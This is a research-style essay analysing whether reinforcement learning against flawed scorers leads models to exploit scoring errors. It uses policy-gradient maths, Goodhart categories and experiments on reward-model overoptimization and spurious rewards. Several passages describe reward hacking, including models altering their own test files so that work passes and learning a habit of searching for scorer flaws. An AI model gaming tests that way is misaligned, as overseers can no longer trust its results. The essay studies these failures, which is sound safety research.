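The details do matter for the strong version, in which the scorer must withstand worst-case search. In supervised learning, the training loss is an average over a given set of examples, so even a perfect minimizer depends only on the scores for those examples. Suppose raters mislabel 30 of 10,000 images. Every network that fits the data repeats those 30 mistakes and may make similar mistakes on similar images, but finding other images that the raters would have mislabeled does not lower the loss. Even if Shah's approximation were exact here, it would not imply that the raters had to be right about every possible image.

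Reinforcement learning averages the reward over the model's own actions. A policy that maximized this average would exploit the scorer's worst mistake, however obscure, wherever doing so scored higher than honest work. If training reliably reached that maximum, designers would need a scorer with no such mistakes anywhere within the model's reach. But the distillation and random-draw experiments all use supervised learning, so they do not directly support the claim that reinforcement learning reaches the maximum. Policy gradients count against the claim, because training cannot directly strengthen an action the model never takes. Turner's distinction between improving a score and maximizing it therefore changes the safety conclusion for reinforcement learning. Whether the scorer must withstand every possible input depends on which actions the model comes to try, and does not follow from how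 gradient descent works.

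## Selecting behaviour by gradient compared with searching for scoring errors

The main answer to the five-premise argument is that training and a grader-optimizer find scoring errors differently. Gradient descent has no model of the scorer, and in reinforcement learning it can directly strengthen an exploit only after the model being trained has produced it by chance. An agent that aims at a high score can read the scorer's code, learn what human raters overlook and work out an input nobody has tried. If this difference is large enough, a scorer could be good enough for training but useless as a planner's goal.

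### How sampling enters the policy gradient

Let π_θ(a) be the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a, and let r(a) be that action's score. Training tries to raise the average score:

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a)

The gradient of log π_θ(a) equals the gradient of π_θ(a) divided by π_θ(a), so the gradient of the average score is

∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = E_{a∼π_θ}[r(a) ∇log π_θ(a)]

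The sum covers every possible action, which for a language model means every possible answer. The expression on the right is an average over actions drawn from the model, so a training program can estimate it by drawing some actions, scoring them and averaging the results. The program gets one score for each action drawn and no information about how the scorer would have scored any other action.

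Programs usually subtract the average score from r(a), which makes the estimates less noisy without changing their expected value. In tasks with several steps, the total reward that follows an action replaces r(a) in the formula.

### An exploit with a probability of one in a million

Suppose a model has only three possible actions, each with its own weight θ_a. A softmax turns the weights into probabilities:

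π(a) = e^{θ_a} / Σ_b e^{θ_b}

The expected update to each weight, at a learning rate of 1, is then

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average score under the current probabilities. The honest action and the mediocre action are worth what they score, while the exploit is worth nothing.

| Action | Starting probability | Score | Expected first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 1 | +0.125 |
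| Mediocre | just under 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Exploit | 0.000001 | 10 | +0.000009 |

A program that scored all three actions and picked the highest-scoring one would immediately choose the exploit. The expected gradient step instead mostly moves probability from the mediocre action to the honest one. The exploit beats the average score by 9.25 and the honest action beats it by only 0.25, but the formula multiplies the exploit's advantage by its probability, which is one in a million.

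A real run draws actions instead of computing the expected update, and the exploit becomes rarer as the honest action becomes more likely. With a learning rate of 0.04, one draw per step and the honest action's probability growing at its expected rate, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once in the first million draws is about 2 percent. If the exploit's probability stayed at one in a million, that chance would be 63 percent, and it would be 9.5 percent in 100,000 draws.

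If the exploit does appear, its effect depends on the size of the step. Suppose the program draws the exploit at the start and updates on that one draw, with the average score subtracted. The exploit's probability rises to 1.7 in a million at a learning rate of 0.04, and to 51 percent at a learning rate of 1. Training can therefore go a long time without finding a scoring error and then adopt it very quickly, so a developer who sees no exploit for most of a run can't infer that the scorer is sound.

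### Where exact gradients end

The example might suggest that gradient training and full search want different things from the scorer, with one settling on honest work and the other on the exploit. This is wrong if the gradients are exact. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that softmax policy gradient converges to the highest-scoring action from any starting weights, provided that scores lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is 2/5. After t steps, the average score falls short of the best possible score by at most

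1/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run.

The theorem applies to the example once the three scores are divided by ten, and a learning rate of 2/5 on the new scale equals 0.04 on the old one. Exact gradient training therefore ends at the exploit. In an approximate solution of the update equations, the exploit's probability falls to its lowest point, about one in two billion, after some 1.7 billion steps. The exploit takes over after about 6.4 billion steps, and for nearly all of that time the model almost always acts honestly.

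Mei and colleagues give a milder example of the same delay. Three actions score 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst starts with a probability of 0.94. If the best action starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, training is close to the best policy after 100 steps. Swapping those two starting probabilities makes the best action less likely at first, and training then needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. The delay can be far longer in tasks that involve many actions in sequence. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a proof that in some of these tasks the method takes exponential time or longer just to bring the shortfall below a constant.

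An exact gradient also uses the score of every action at every step, including actions that a sampled run would probably never draw. Mei and colleagues leave noisy gradients to future work. Their result shows that the process heads toward the exploit, but does not guarantee that a run of realistic length reaches it.

Developers often try to shorten such delays, for example by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. Mei and colleagues prove that training with exact gradients then approaches its optimum exponentially fast. The bonus shifts that optimum slightly, to a softmax of the scores divided by the bonus's weight. With a weight of 1 in the three-action example, the exploit has a probability of 99.98 percent at this optimum. A bonus that helps a model find unusual good answers can also help it find unusual bad ones. But Mei and colleagues doubt that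 an entropy bonus is a satisfactory way to explore, because it ignores which actions the model is uncertain about.

With a realistic number of actions, the guarantees are of little use for any feasible run. When all K actions start equally likely, the proven limit on the shortfall after t steps is 5K²/t. A language model writing a 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, each counted as an action.

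But the theorems also assume that each action has its own weight. A neural network shares its weights among all its outputs, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others. Rewarding mild flattery might make heavy flattery more likely before the model has ever tried heavy flattery. The claim that training strengthens only what the model has tried is therefore strictly true for the three-action table but only loosely true for a network.

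### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, divides optimizers into two rough clusters. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and keep the best, and only its final output matters. A controller can take only one path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and then choose among them. Demski counts stochastic gradient descent as selection, even though its feedback is imperfect.

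A planning agent combines the two. A chess program is a controller, because each move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possible continuations. An agent that plans in the physical world searches in the same way, using a model of that world. As Demski points out, its search can do only as well as the model allows, and the agent's success depends on the real consequences of its actions.

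This gives each process an advantage in finding scoring errors. Training tests its candidates on the actual scorer, so it needs no theory of how the scorer works, and any exploit it strengthens has earned a high score. A planner can be mistaken about the scorer and carry out an exploit that fails. But it can consider a million inputs without submitting any, so the people watching it may see no failed attempts. It can also use knowledge unrelated to its own past scores, such as a manual for the testing software.

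The line between the clusters is not sharp. *Selection vs Control* mentions search algorithms that model how good the candidates are and use that model to decide what to try next. Ordinary policy-gradient training does not do this. Many versions train a second network, called a critic, to predict scores, but they use its predictions to judge whether an action did better than expected, not to look for new actions. It is therefore too strong to say that these versions have no model of the scorer, but they have no planner that uses the model to search for errors.

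### Whether local search is gentler than random sampling

Scott Garrabrant suspected that a process that moves in small steps and plans nothing would do more damage to a flawed score, contrary to the assumption behind the counter-reply. *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart?* compares two ways of designing a rocket. In the first, an AI optimizes designs to meet written specifications, and a person looks at samples until one seems good. In the second, the AI also optimizes for approval by an accurate model of that person. Garrabrant worries more about the second, because human approval might be a good guide to human value even over many sampled plans, but a bad one once local search has adjusted the plans to win approval.

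Garrabrant proposed testing the idea by generating a true value function and a flawed proxy for it, then comparing two sets of points with the same high proxy score. One set comes from random draws alone, and the other from random draws followed by small uphill steps on the proxy. If the second set has less true value, local search does more harm than random sampling at the same proxy score.

The uphill steps in this test follow the gradient of the proxy, whereas policy-gradient training never differentiates the scorer. The test is closer to the standard way of making adversarial examples, in which researchers follow an image classifier's gradient to find small changes that make it misclassify an image. A bad result would be stronger evidence against training set-ups that pass gradients back through a learned scorer than against those that don't.

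The replies to Garrabrant focused on the shape of the errors. John Maxwell observed that the slope of the proxy is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error, so each step mostly follows whichever is steeper. If the error has many narrow peaks with broad bases, local search will climb them, while random draws will rarely land on them. Another participant compared local search to water flowing downhill across the United States. The water is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because far more land drains towards the river. The participant argued that working rockets probably have many nearly working neighbors, while small changes ruin a rocket whose shape spells out a message to the experimenter. On that view, local search would be the safer method.

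A third reply concerned the amount of optimization, which researchers sometimes measure in bits, where n bits means picking the best of 2ⁿ random draws. The participant guessed from the success of image classifiers that gradient descent can supply somewhere between thousands and trillions of bits. Even a thousand bits means picking the best of about 10³⁰¹ draws, far more than anyone could sample, so a low starting probability is weaker protection than the three-action example implies.

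Suppose an exploit consists of ten independent choices, each with a probability of one in 100. The whole exploit has a probability of one in 10²⁰, so a model would almost certainly never produce it by chance. But if each choice raises the score a little by itself, training can strengthen all ten separately, because each turns up about once in 100 draws. If the score rises only when all ten occur together, training has nothing to reinforce until the full exploit appears. A planner that understands the scorer could find the exploit in either case. The gap between selection and deliberate search is therefore widest for exploits that raise the score only when complete.

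### Which failures need an adversary

Garrabrant's question is about Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers.

| Type | How the score and the aim come apart | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses favorable errors | Selection |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship fails | Selection strong enough to reach those conditions |
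| Causal | Someone changes the score, or something connected with it, and breaks the relationship | An intervention |
| Adversarial | Another agent takes advantage of the chosen score for its own ends | A second agent with different goals |

Picking the best of 1,000 answers by a noisy score produces a regressional failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this type as the easiest to beat, since someone who knows how noisy the score is can correct for it with Bayes' theorem. Extremal failures are harder to foresee because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a reward model trained on ordinary answers could go wrong on answers unlike any its raters saw.

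Neither type involves anyone who wants the score to fail. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which excessive optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. As in the results of Kwa and colleagues, the outcome depends on the tail of the error.

The coding model that alters its own tests is harder to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which makes the grades worthless as a measure of learning. They call this a causal failure if the teacher is also the person relying on the grades, but treat it separately if someone else is trying to steer the teacher. By the same reasoning, altering the tests is an intervention without an opponent if the model does it only because training strengthened an accidental success, but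 the model is an adversary if it does so in pursuit of its own goal. The edits to the test files could be exactly the same in both cases.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier account of the four types, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and notes that this type refers to agents, while the others have mostly statistical definitions. The model that altered its tests supports this objection, since observers can't always tell from a failure which type it was.

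In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases, which they link to Campbell's law about the corruption of social statistics, an adversarial agent learns which score a regulator will use and acts first, favoring situations in which the score's errors correlate with the agent's own goal. When the regulator later selects for high scores, that selection also serves the agent. One of the two authors told Turner that grader-optimization was trivially an example of this. Random errors don't tend to line up with anyone's aims, so a scorer that copes well with them may still fail against an agent that arranges the errors.

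### What differently trained agents think of

Turner distinguishes values-executors from grader-optimizers. For the distinction to hold, he has to explain why an agent that cares about diamonds would not end up attacking its own diamond-recognizing component, since doing so would also make a plan look good. His answer is about which plans the agent thinks of in the first place.

Turner compares an animal-welfare activist with a businessman. The activist judges plans by the happiness of animals, and the businessman judges them by the success of a firm. They also think of different plans, because years of caring about different things have given them different experience and habits of thought. Turner concludes that designers cannot swap an agent's plan generator and grader independently, because rewards shape both together.

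This is why Turner expected the two versions of his diamond planner to think of different plans. The version rewarded for high verdicts has learned tricks for handling the grader, while the version rewarded for making diamonds has learned about mining or chemistry. The second version might accidentally find a plan that its diamond-recognizing component overrates, but Turner would be surprised if it proposed attacking parts of its own thinking, because it has never been rewarded for doing so.

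In terms of the three-action example, Turner claims that the exploit starts with a far lower probability in one agent than in the other. That is plausible, and it would matter a lot for an agent that considers few plans. But as Shah objected, Turner doesn't explain how the agents would come to have such different histories. Even with a scorer that approves exactly when there are diamonds, making diamonds and winning approval earn the same rewards. If the diamond-making agent sometimes fools the scorer and is rewarded for it, its history becomes more like the other agent's.

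### Harmful ideas from limited search

In the discussion of Turner's essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai doubted that a low density of bad plans was enough. Turner had said that closing off large parts of the space of plans would be wiser than searching all of it. Dai answered that the agent would still look for the best plan in the part that remained, and might find one that fooled it. People already search in this limited way, and they fairly often fall for scams, join cults or invent wild ideologies.

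Turner agreed that there was a risk and asked how large it was. He said that he usually considers at most three plans in a planning session, and that his planning depends mostly on habits that determine what he thinks of next. He also expected an agent that understands itself to avoid thoughts likely to corrupt its judgement. In most scams and cults, he said, other people do the adversarial work of shaping ideas to win over their victims.

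Dai thought many strange religions and philosophies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner said this had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, though he didn't consider it important for his original argument about agents that search for the highest grade. He added that major religions had presumably been through a kind of selection, in which the more persuasive ideas spread without requiring deliberate choice. That remark supports the other side of the larger dispute, because if persuasive falsehoods can evolve without anyone designing them, selection alone can find weaknesses in human judgement, which is the scorer in much of AI training.

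Dai's last point was that, to be as capable as a human society, an AI might have to search as much as a whole society does, possibly in unfamiliar territory where dangerous ideas are more common. Suppose one plan in a million would corrupt the judgement of whoever considered it. Someone who considered three plans a day would meet such a plan about once in 900 years, but a million people doing the same would meet about three a day between them.

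Those figures assume that agents don't get better at avoiding bad plans, but Turner expects a capable agent that doesn't want to be fooled to do so. Whether that skill improves as fast as the amount of search grows is an open empirical question, and neither Turner nor Dai offered evidence on it. Dai's argument does show that the distinction between selection and deliberate search can't rest entirely on good motives. An agent that never looks for errors in its own judgement will still run into some if it considers enough plans, so its evaluations need to be more reliable the more it searches, even if they never have to withstand every possible input.

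## Experiments on gradient training with flawed scores

The reply's fourth premise is that selection on a flawed score favors behavior that exploits the flaws. Researchers can test this by deliberately adding errors to the score for a task whose right answers they know. They then train a model on that score and check whether its answers are right or match the errors.

### Wrong labels

The simplest way to spoil a score is to mislabel the training data of an image classifier. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network with 1.6 million weights matched all of the random labels, then classified 9.8 percent of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. The same network got 85.8 percent right after training on the true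 labels. On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, a network matched 95.2 percent of about a million random labels. With the training settings unchanged, random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, because a method that can fit random labels doesn't choose from a simple set of models, yet it does well on real data.

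Gradient descent can thus fit a score unrelated to the task. But when every label is random, there is no true pattern to learn, so the experiment can't show whether a network learns true patterns before it fits wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) instead corrupted between 20 and 80 percent of the training data. With partly random labels, accuracy on images outside the training set peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the wrong ones. The researchers concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and only later memorize the exceptions.

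If so, stopping early should help. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, tried this on images of handwritten digits, replacing some of the labels at random, in some cases half or more. After 200 passes through the data, the network reproduced nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones. When training stopped after a few passes, the network gave the true digit for almost every training image, even with half the labels randomized.

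A random replacement is sometimes right by luck, so at that level of corruption about 55 percent of the labels were still correct. Each wrong digit accounted for only about 5 percent, which left the true label by far the most common one for any given shape. Li and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, on data that fall into tight clusters. With two classes, early stopping recovers every true label as long as no more than a quarter of the labels in any cluster are wrong. The weights have to move far from their starting values to fit even one wrong label that sits close to a correctly labeled example.

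The limit applies to each cluster separately. If raters make mistakes at random, most labels in every cluster are still right. But if they mistake one company's newsletters for spam, nearly all the labels in that cluster are wrong. That mistake is a simple pattern, so the network should learn it early, and early stopping would not remove it. The label experiments therefore count against the fourth premise only where errors are scattered, while an exploit that a model can use repeatedly depends on a consistent error.

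The direction of an error also matters in reinforcement learning. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examined agents whose rewards came from vision-language models, which relate images to text. False positives, which reward an agent that hasn't reached its goal, lowered final performance more than false negatives, which withhold a reward the agent has earned. This is probably because an agent can collect a false reward repeatedly, while a missing reward only deprives it of a chance to learn.

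### Why a flawed reward helps first and harms later

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account of how training on a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward, can improve true performance for a while and then damage it. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states. For any policy, they list how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list is the policy's occupancy measure, η. The expected total reward is then a simple weighted sum:

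J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of these lists, and training moves the policy's list in that direction. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat faces, and its corners are the lists of policies that never randomize.

The same thing happens in two dimensions. Suppose a writing assistant can vary its accuracy x and its padding y, each between 0 and 1. The value to readers is 2x − y, but raters mistake length for thoroughness and give a score of 2x + y. The score rises most steeply when the assistant adds accuracy twice as fast as padding.

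| Stage | Accuracy | Padding | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Once accuracy can't rise further, padding is the only way left to raise the score. The assistant was adding padding from the start, but its growing accuracy hid the harm. Neither its aim nor its information about the raters has changed.

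Karwowski and colleagues show that early training always raises the true reward if the policy starts inside the shape and the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward. This becomes more likely with a larger angle between the rewards and with more training.

To see how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, the researchers built small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. In the rest, optimizing the proxy as hard as possible did not cause this decline.

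They also derived a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's length as a vector. For the writing assistant, the angle is about 53 degrees and the threshold is 1.79. The score climbs by 2.24 per unit of distance in the first stretch and by 1 in the second, so the rule stops training at the turn, where true value is highest. In the simulated worlds, the rule prevented every decline in true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle. Developers would also need a reliable estimate of θ.

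These results support the fourth premise without any agent that tries to fool its scorer. But they come from value iteration, an exact method that uses the reward of every state. They therefore show what behavior optimizing a flawed reward leads to, but not how soon a run that learns from samples would reach it.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal distance

A language model has too many possible answers to sample them all, so experiments on language models are a better test of training by sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared two ways of optimizing against the same flawed scorer. Best-of-n samples n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, here with PPO, uses the scores to update the weights.

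Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in their place. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

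They plotted the gold score against the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all answers y. If the starting model says yes and no equally often and the trained model always says yes, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Swapping the two models generally gives a different number, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 for the best of 60,000 answers.

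With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

The starting model scores zero by definition, and α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

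The best-of-n result is strong evidence for the fourth premise. Best-of-n only chooses among the unmodified model's answers, yet the gold score still eventually falls, so the fall requires neither gradients nor planning. Independent, normally distributed errors would not produce this fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal, meaning that optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had smaller β for both methods, so their scores remained more reliable under optimization.

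At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n before the peak and lost less after it. The researchers warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, so this result may not mean that gradient training is gentler. Changes that affect neither score can still increase a model's divergence from its starting point. Each step of reinforcement learning also builds on the previous one, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

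The methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, which is closer to the test Garrabrant proposed for local search and random sampling. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, as Garrabrant feared, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. However, PPO never differentiates the proxy, so the result doesn't settle his question.

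A more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more. A model with 6 billion weights reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically exploit a scorer more. However, the researchers tried only two sizes and thought both models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. They cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so, and language models have since learned to cheat on coding tasks. The gold scores also came from a reward model, so the experiments leave out the mistakes human raters make about what they want.

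*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data improved gold scores but could not describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a scorer learns from M comparisons and the optimized policy stays within a KL divergence of K, the average gain is at most

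σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K applies even with a perfect scorer, because a policy near its starting point can't improve very much. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no policy can do better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M.

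With a fixed scorer, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons for each additional unit of KL divergence to be useful. If σ and p are both 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit only from 4.2 to 5.2. Beyond that limit, more optimization risks making answers worse.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. The fit also held when the comparisons were noisy, consistent with the finding that networks cope well with scattered label errors. The experiments used best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights the starting model's answers in favor of high proxy scores, so they don't provide a new curve for policy-gradient training. They do refine the reply's point about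 strength by showing that an imperfect scorer is useful up to a certain amount of optimization, which grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data used to train the scorer.

### Random and wrong rewards

In some experiments, a bad reward has done far less harm than the fourth premise suggests. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program normally rewards answers that match a known solution. They replaced that reward with worse ones and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before this training.

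| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The random reward is the strangest case, because by the policy-gradient formula it should teach nothing on average. If the reward r does not depend on the action, the expected update is

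E[r ∇log π] = E[r] × E[∇log π] = 0

since raising the probability of some answers must lower that of others by the same total. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to a detail of GRPO, the training method. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and limits how far one update can change any probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a word that has a probability of 0.9 could in principle rise to 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains its rise. It does stop the word's fall at 0.72. For a word with a probability of 0.01, the limit restrains movement in both directions. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel, and training amplifies whatever the model already tended to do.

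On this account, Qwen improved because its existing habits happened to suit mathematics. A follow-up post by the same researchers, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that other kinds of model don't show the effect. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, improved only with informative rewards. The post also reports that, without any training, a meaningless prompt improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default prompt, which suggests that Qwen already had much of the ability.

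*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) instead attributes Qwen's improvement to data contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test material during earlier training. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards, with inverted rewards given only for incorrect solutions, and with rewards for matching a common wrong answer. If Qwen had memorized solutions, anything that pushed it toward its most familiar outputs could raise its score without improving its reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea by tracing the change to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model that had learned to reason better would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

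*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards under clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Its researchers believe their training questions were uncontaminated because none of the datasets appear among Qwen's listed sources. This is useful evidence about the training questions but does not show that the test questions were new to the model.

The two explanations are compatible. Clipping could push the model toward its most probable outputs, and contamination could be the reason those outputs were correct. Either way, the model did not learn which answers were right from the reward. This favors Turner's picture of reward as a chisel over any picture in which a model simply becomes whatever the reward favors. The random reward is weak evidence about exploits because it contains no consistent error for a model to exploit. The reward for incorrect answers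 is more relevant, and it also improved accuracy. But if random rewards can amplify a model's good habits, they can also amplify its bad ones, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone which behavior training will strengthen.

### Whether training prefers solutions near the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes more generally that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends toward those closest in KL divergence to the starting model. If this is right, training might lead to an ordinary solution rather than a strange exploit that earns the same reward.

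In a study of why models forget old skills when they learn new ones, researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates supplied answers. At similar levels of success on the new task, the reinforcement learning copies kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised copies lost a good deal.

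A smaller experiment isolated the cause of forgetting. A network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so many different solutions earned full marks. The distance between the trained network's outputs on the new task and those of the starting network, measured by KL divergence, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting here and 71 percent in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. The researchers then worked out which correct labeling was closest to the starting network's outputs and trained a network on it with supervised learning. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

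Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on science questions. The two that used the model's own answers moved it less than the two that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not the method also penalized bad answers. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-n. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and their reward stopped increasing once the model succeeded. A reward model's score has no such ceiling, so training can keep moving the policy to increase it.

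When rewards are either 0 or 1, sampling answers from a model and keeping only the successful ones produces the always-successful distribution closest to the original, as measured by D_KL(π‖π₀). Building on this, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully successful policy that the model can represent.

That last condition determines whether the tendency protects against exploits. In the earlier coding example, honest attempts passed the tests half the time, and one attempt in 1,000 altered the tests and always passed. If the model can learn to write only programs that pass, the closest successful policy is honest 99.8 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.7. A policy that always alters the tests is much further away, at about 6.9. Training would then leave the exploit rare but wouldn't remove it.

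But if the problems are so hard that honest attempts fail half the time whatever the model learns, the only policy that always passes is the one that always alters the tests. That makes it the nearest successful policy, and by the same theorem training moves directly toward it. A preference for nearby solutions therefore helps most on tasks the model can learn to do honestly, and fails on tasks beyond its ability.

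Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not exploitation, in models of moderate size. Their theorem covers only rewards of 0 and 1. When an exploit scores higher than any honest answer, as in the three-action example, no honest policy reaches the top score, so the preference for policies close to the starting model no longer leads training to an honest one.

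## When training produces a model that looks for scoring errors itself

A model trained by gradient descent might reason about its scorer, even though gradient descent itself does not. If looking for scoring errors raises the score, training can strengthen that habit like any other. The model then deliberately searches for errors in the scorer, which is the behavior that alarmed Turner about grader-optimizers, even if nobody set out to build one.

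### From a lucky exploit to a habit

For a model to start looking for scoring errors itself, it first has to produce an exploit during training, and the scorer has to reward that exploit. The update then has to strengthen a more general behavior, such as inspecting the tests before starting work. Finally, the model has to carry that behavior over to new tasks and be capable enough to find exploits there.

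How easily a model produces its first exploit depends on what it can already do. In the three-action example, the exploit was so rare that training might never have sampled it. A language model can find exploits more easily because its training text describes many ways to cheat on a test. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuning models on examples of exploits mostly made them more reliable at finding exploits they could already find when asked to look. One exception was replacing the function under test with a mock version, which two of the models managed only after fine-tuning. When not asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

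Training can reinforce the habit of looking for scoring errors even if no exploit works on more than one task. Suppose every training task has its own flaw, and honest attempts pass half the time. At first, the model starts 1 percent of its attempts by inspecting the tests. It finds an exploit in 60 percent of these attempts and works honestly in the rest, so 80 percent of them pass. If developers train the model to imitate its passing attempts, the odds of inspecting the tests grow by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each round. After ten rounds, the model inspects the tests in about 53 percent of its attempts. Given a new task with an unfamiliar flaw, it cheats about 32 percent of the time, up from 0.6 percent before training.

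However, the habit spreads only if it raises the model's average score. If inspecting the tests takes so much time that attempts that find no exploit pass only 45 percent of the time, more than about 15 percent of the training tasks must have a flaw of this kind for the habit to spread. Training might therefore never produce a model that looks for scoring errors if they are all rare, but a model that learns to look because some errors are common could also find the rare ones.

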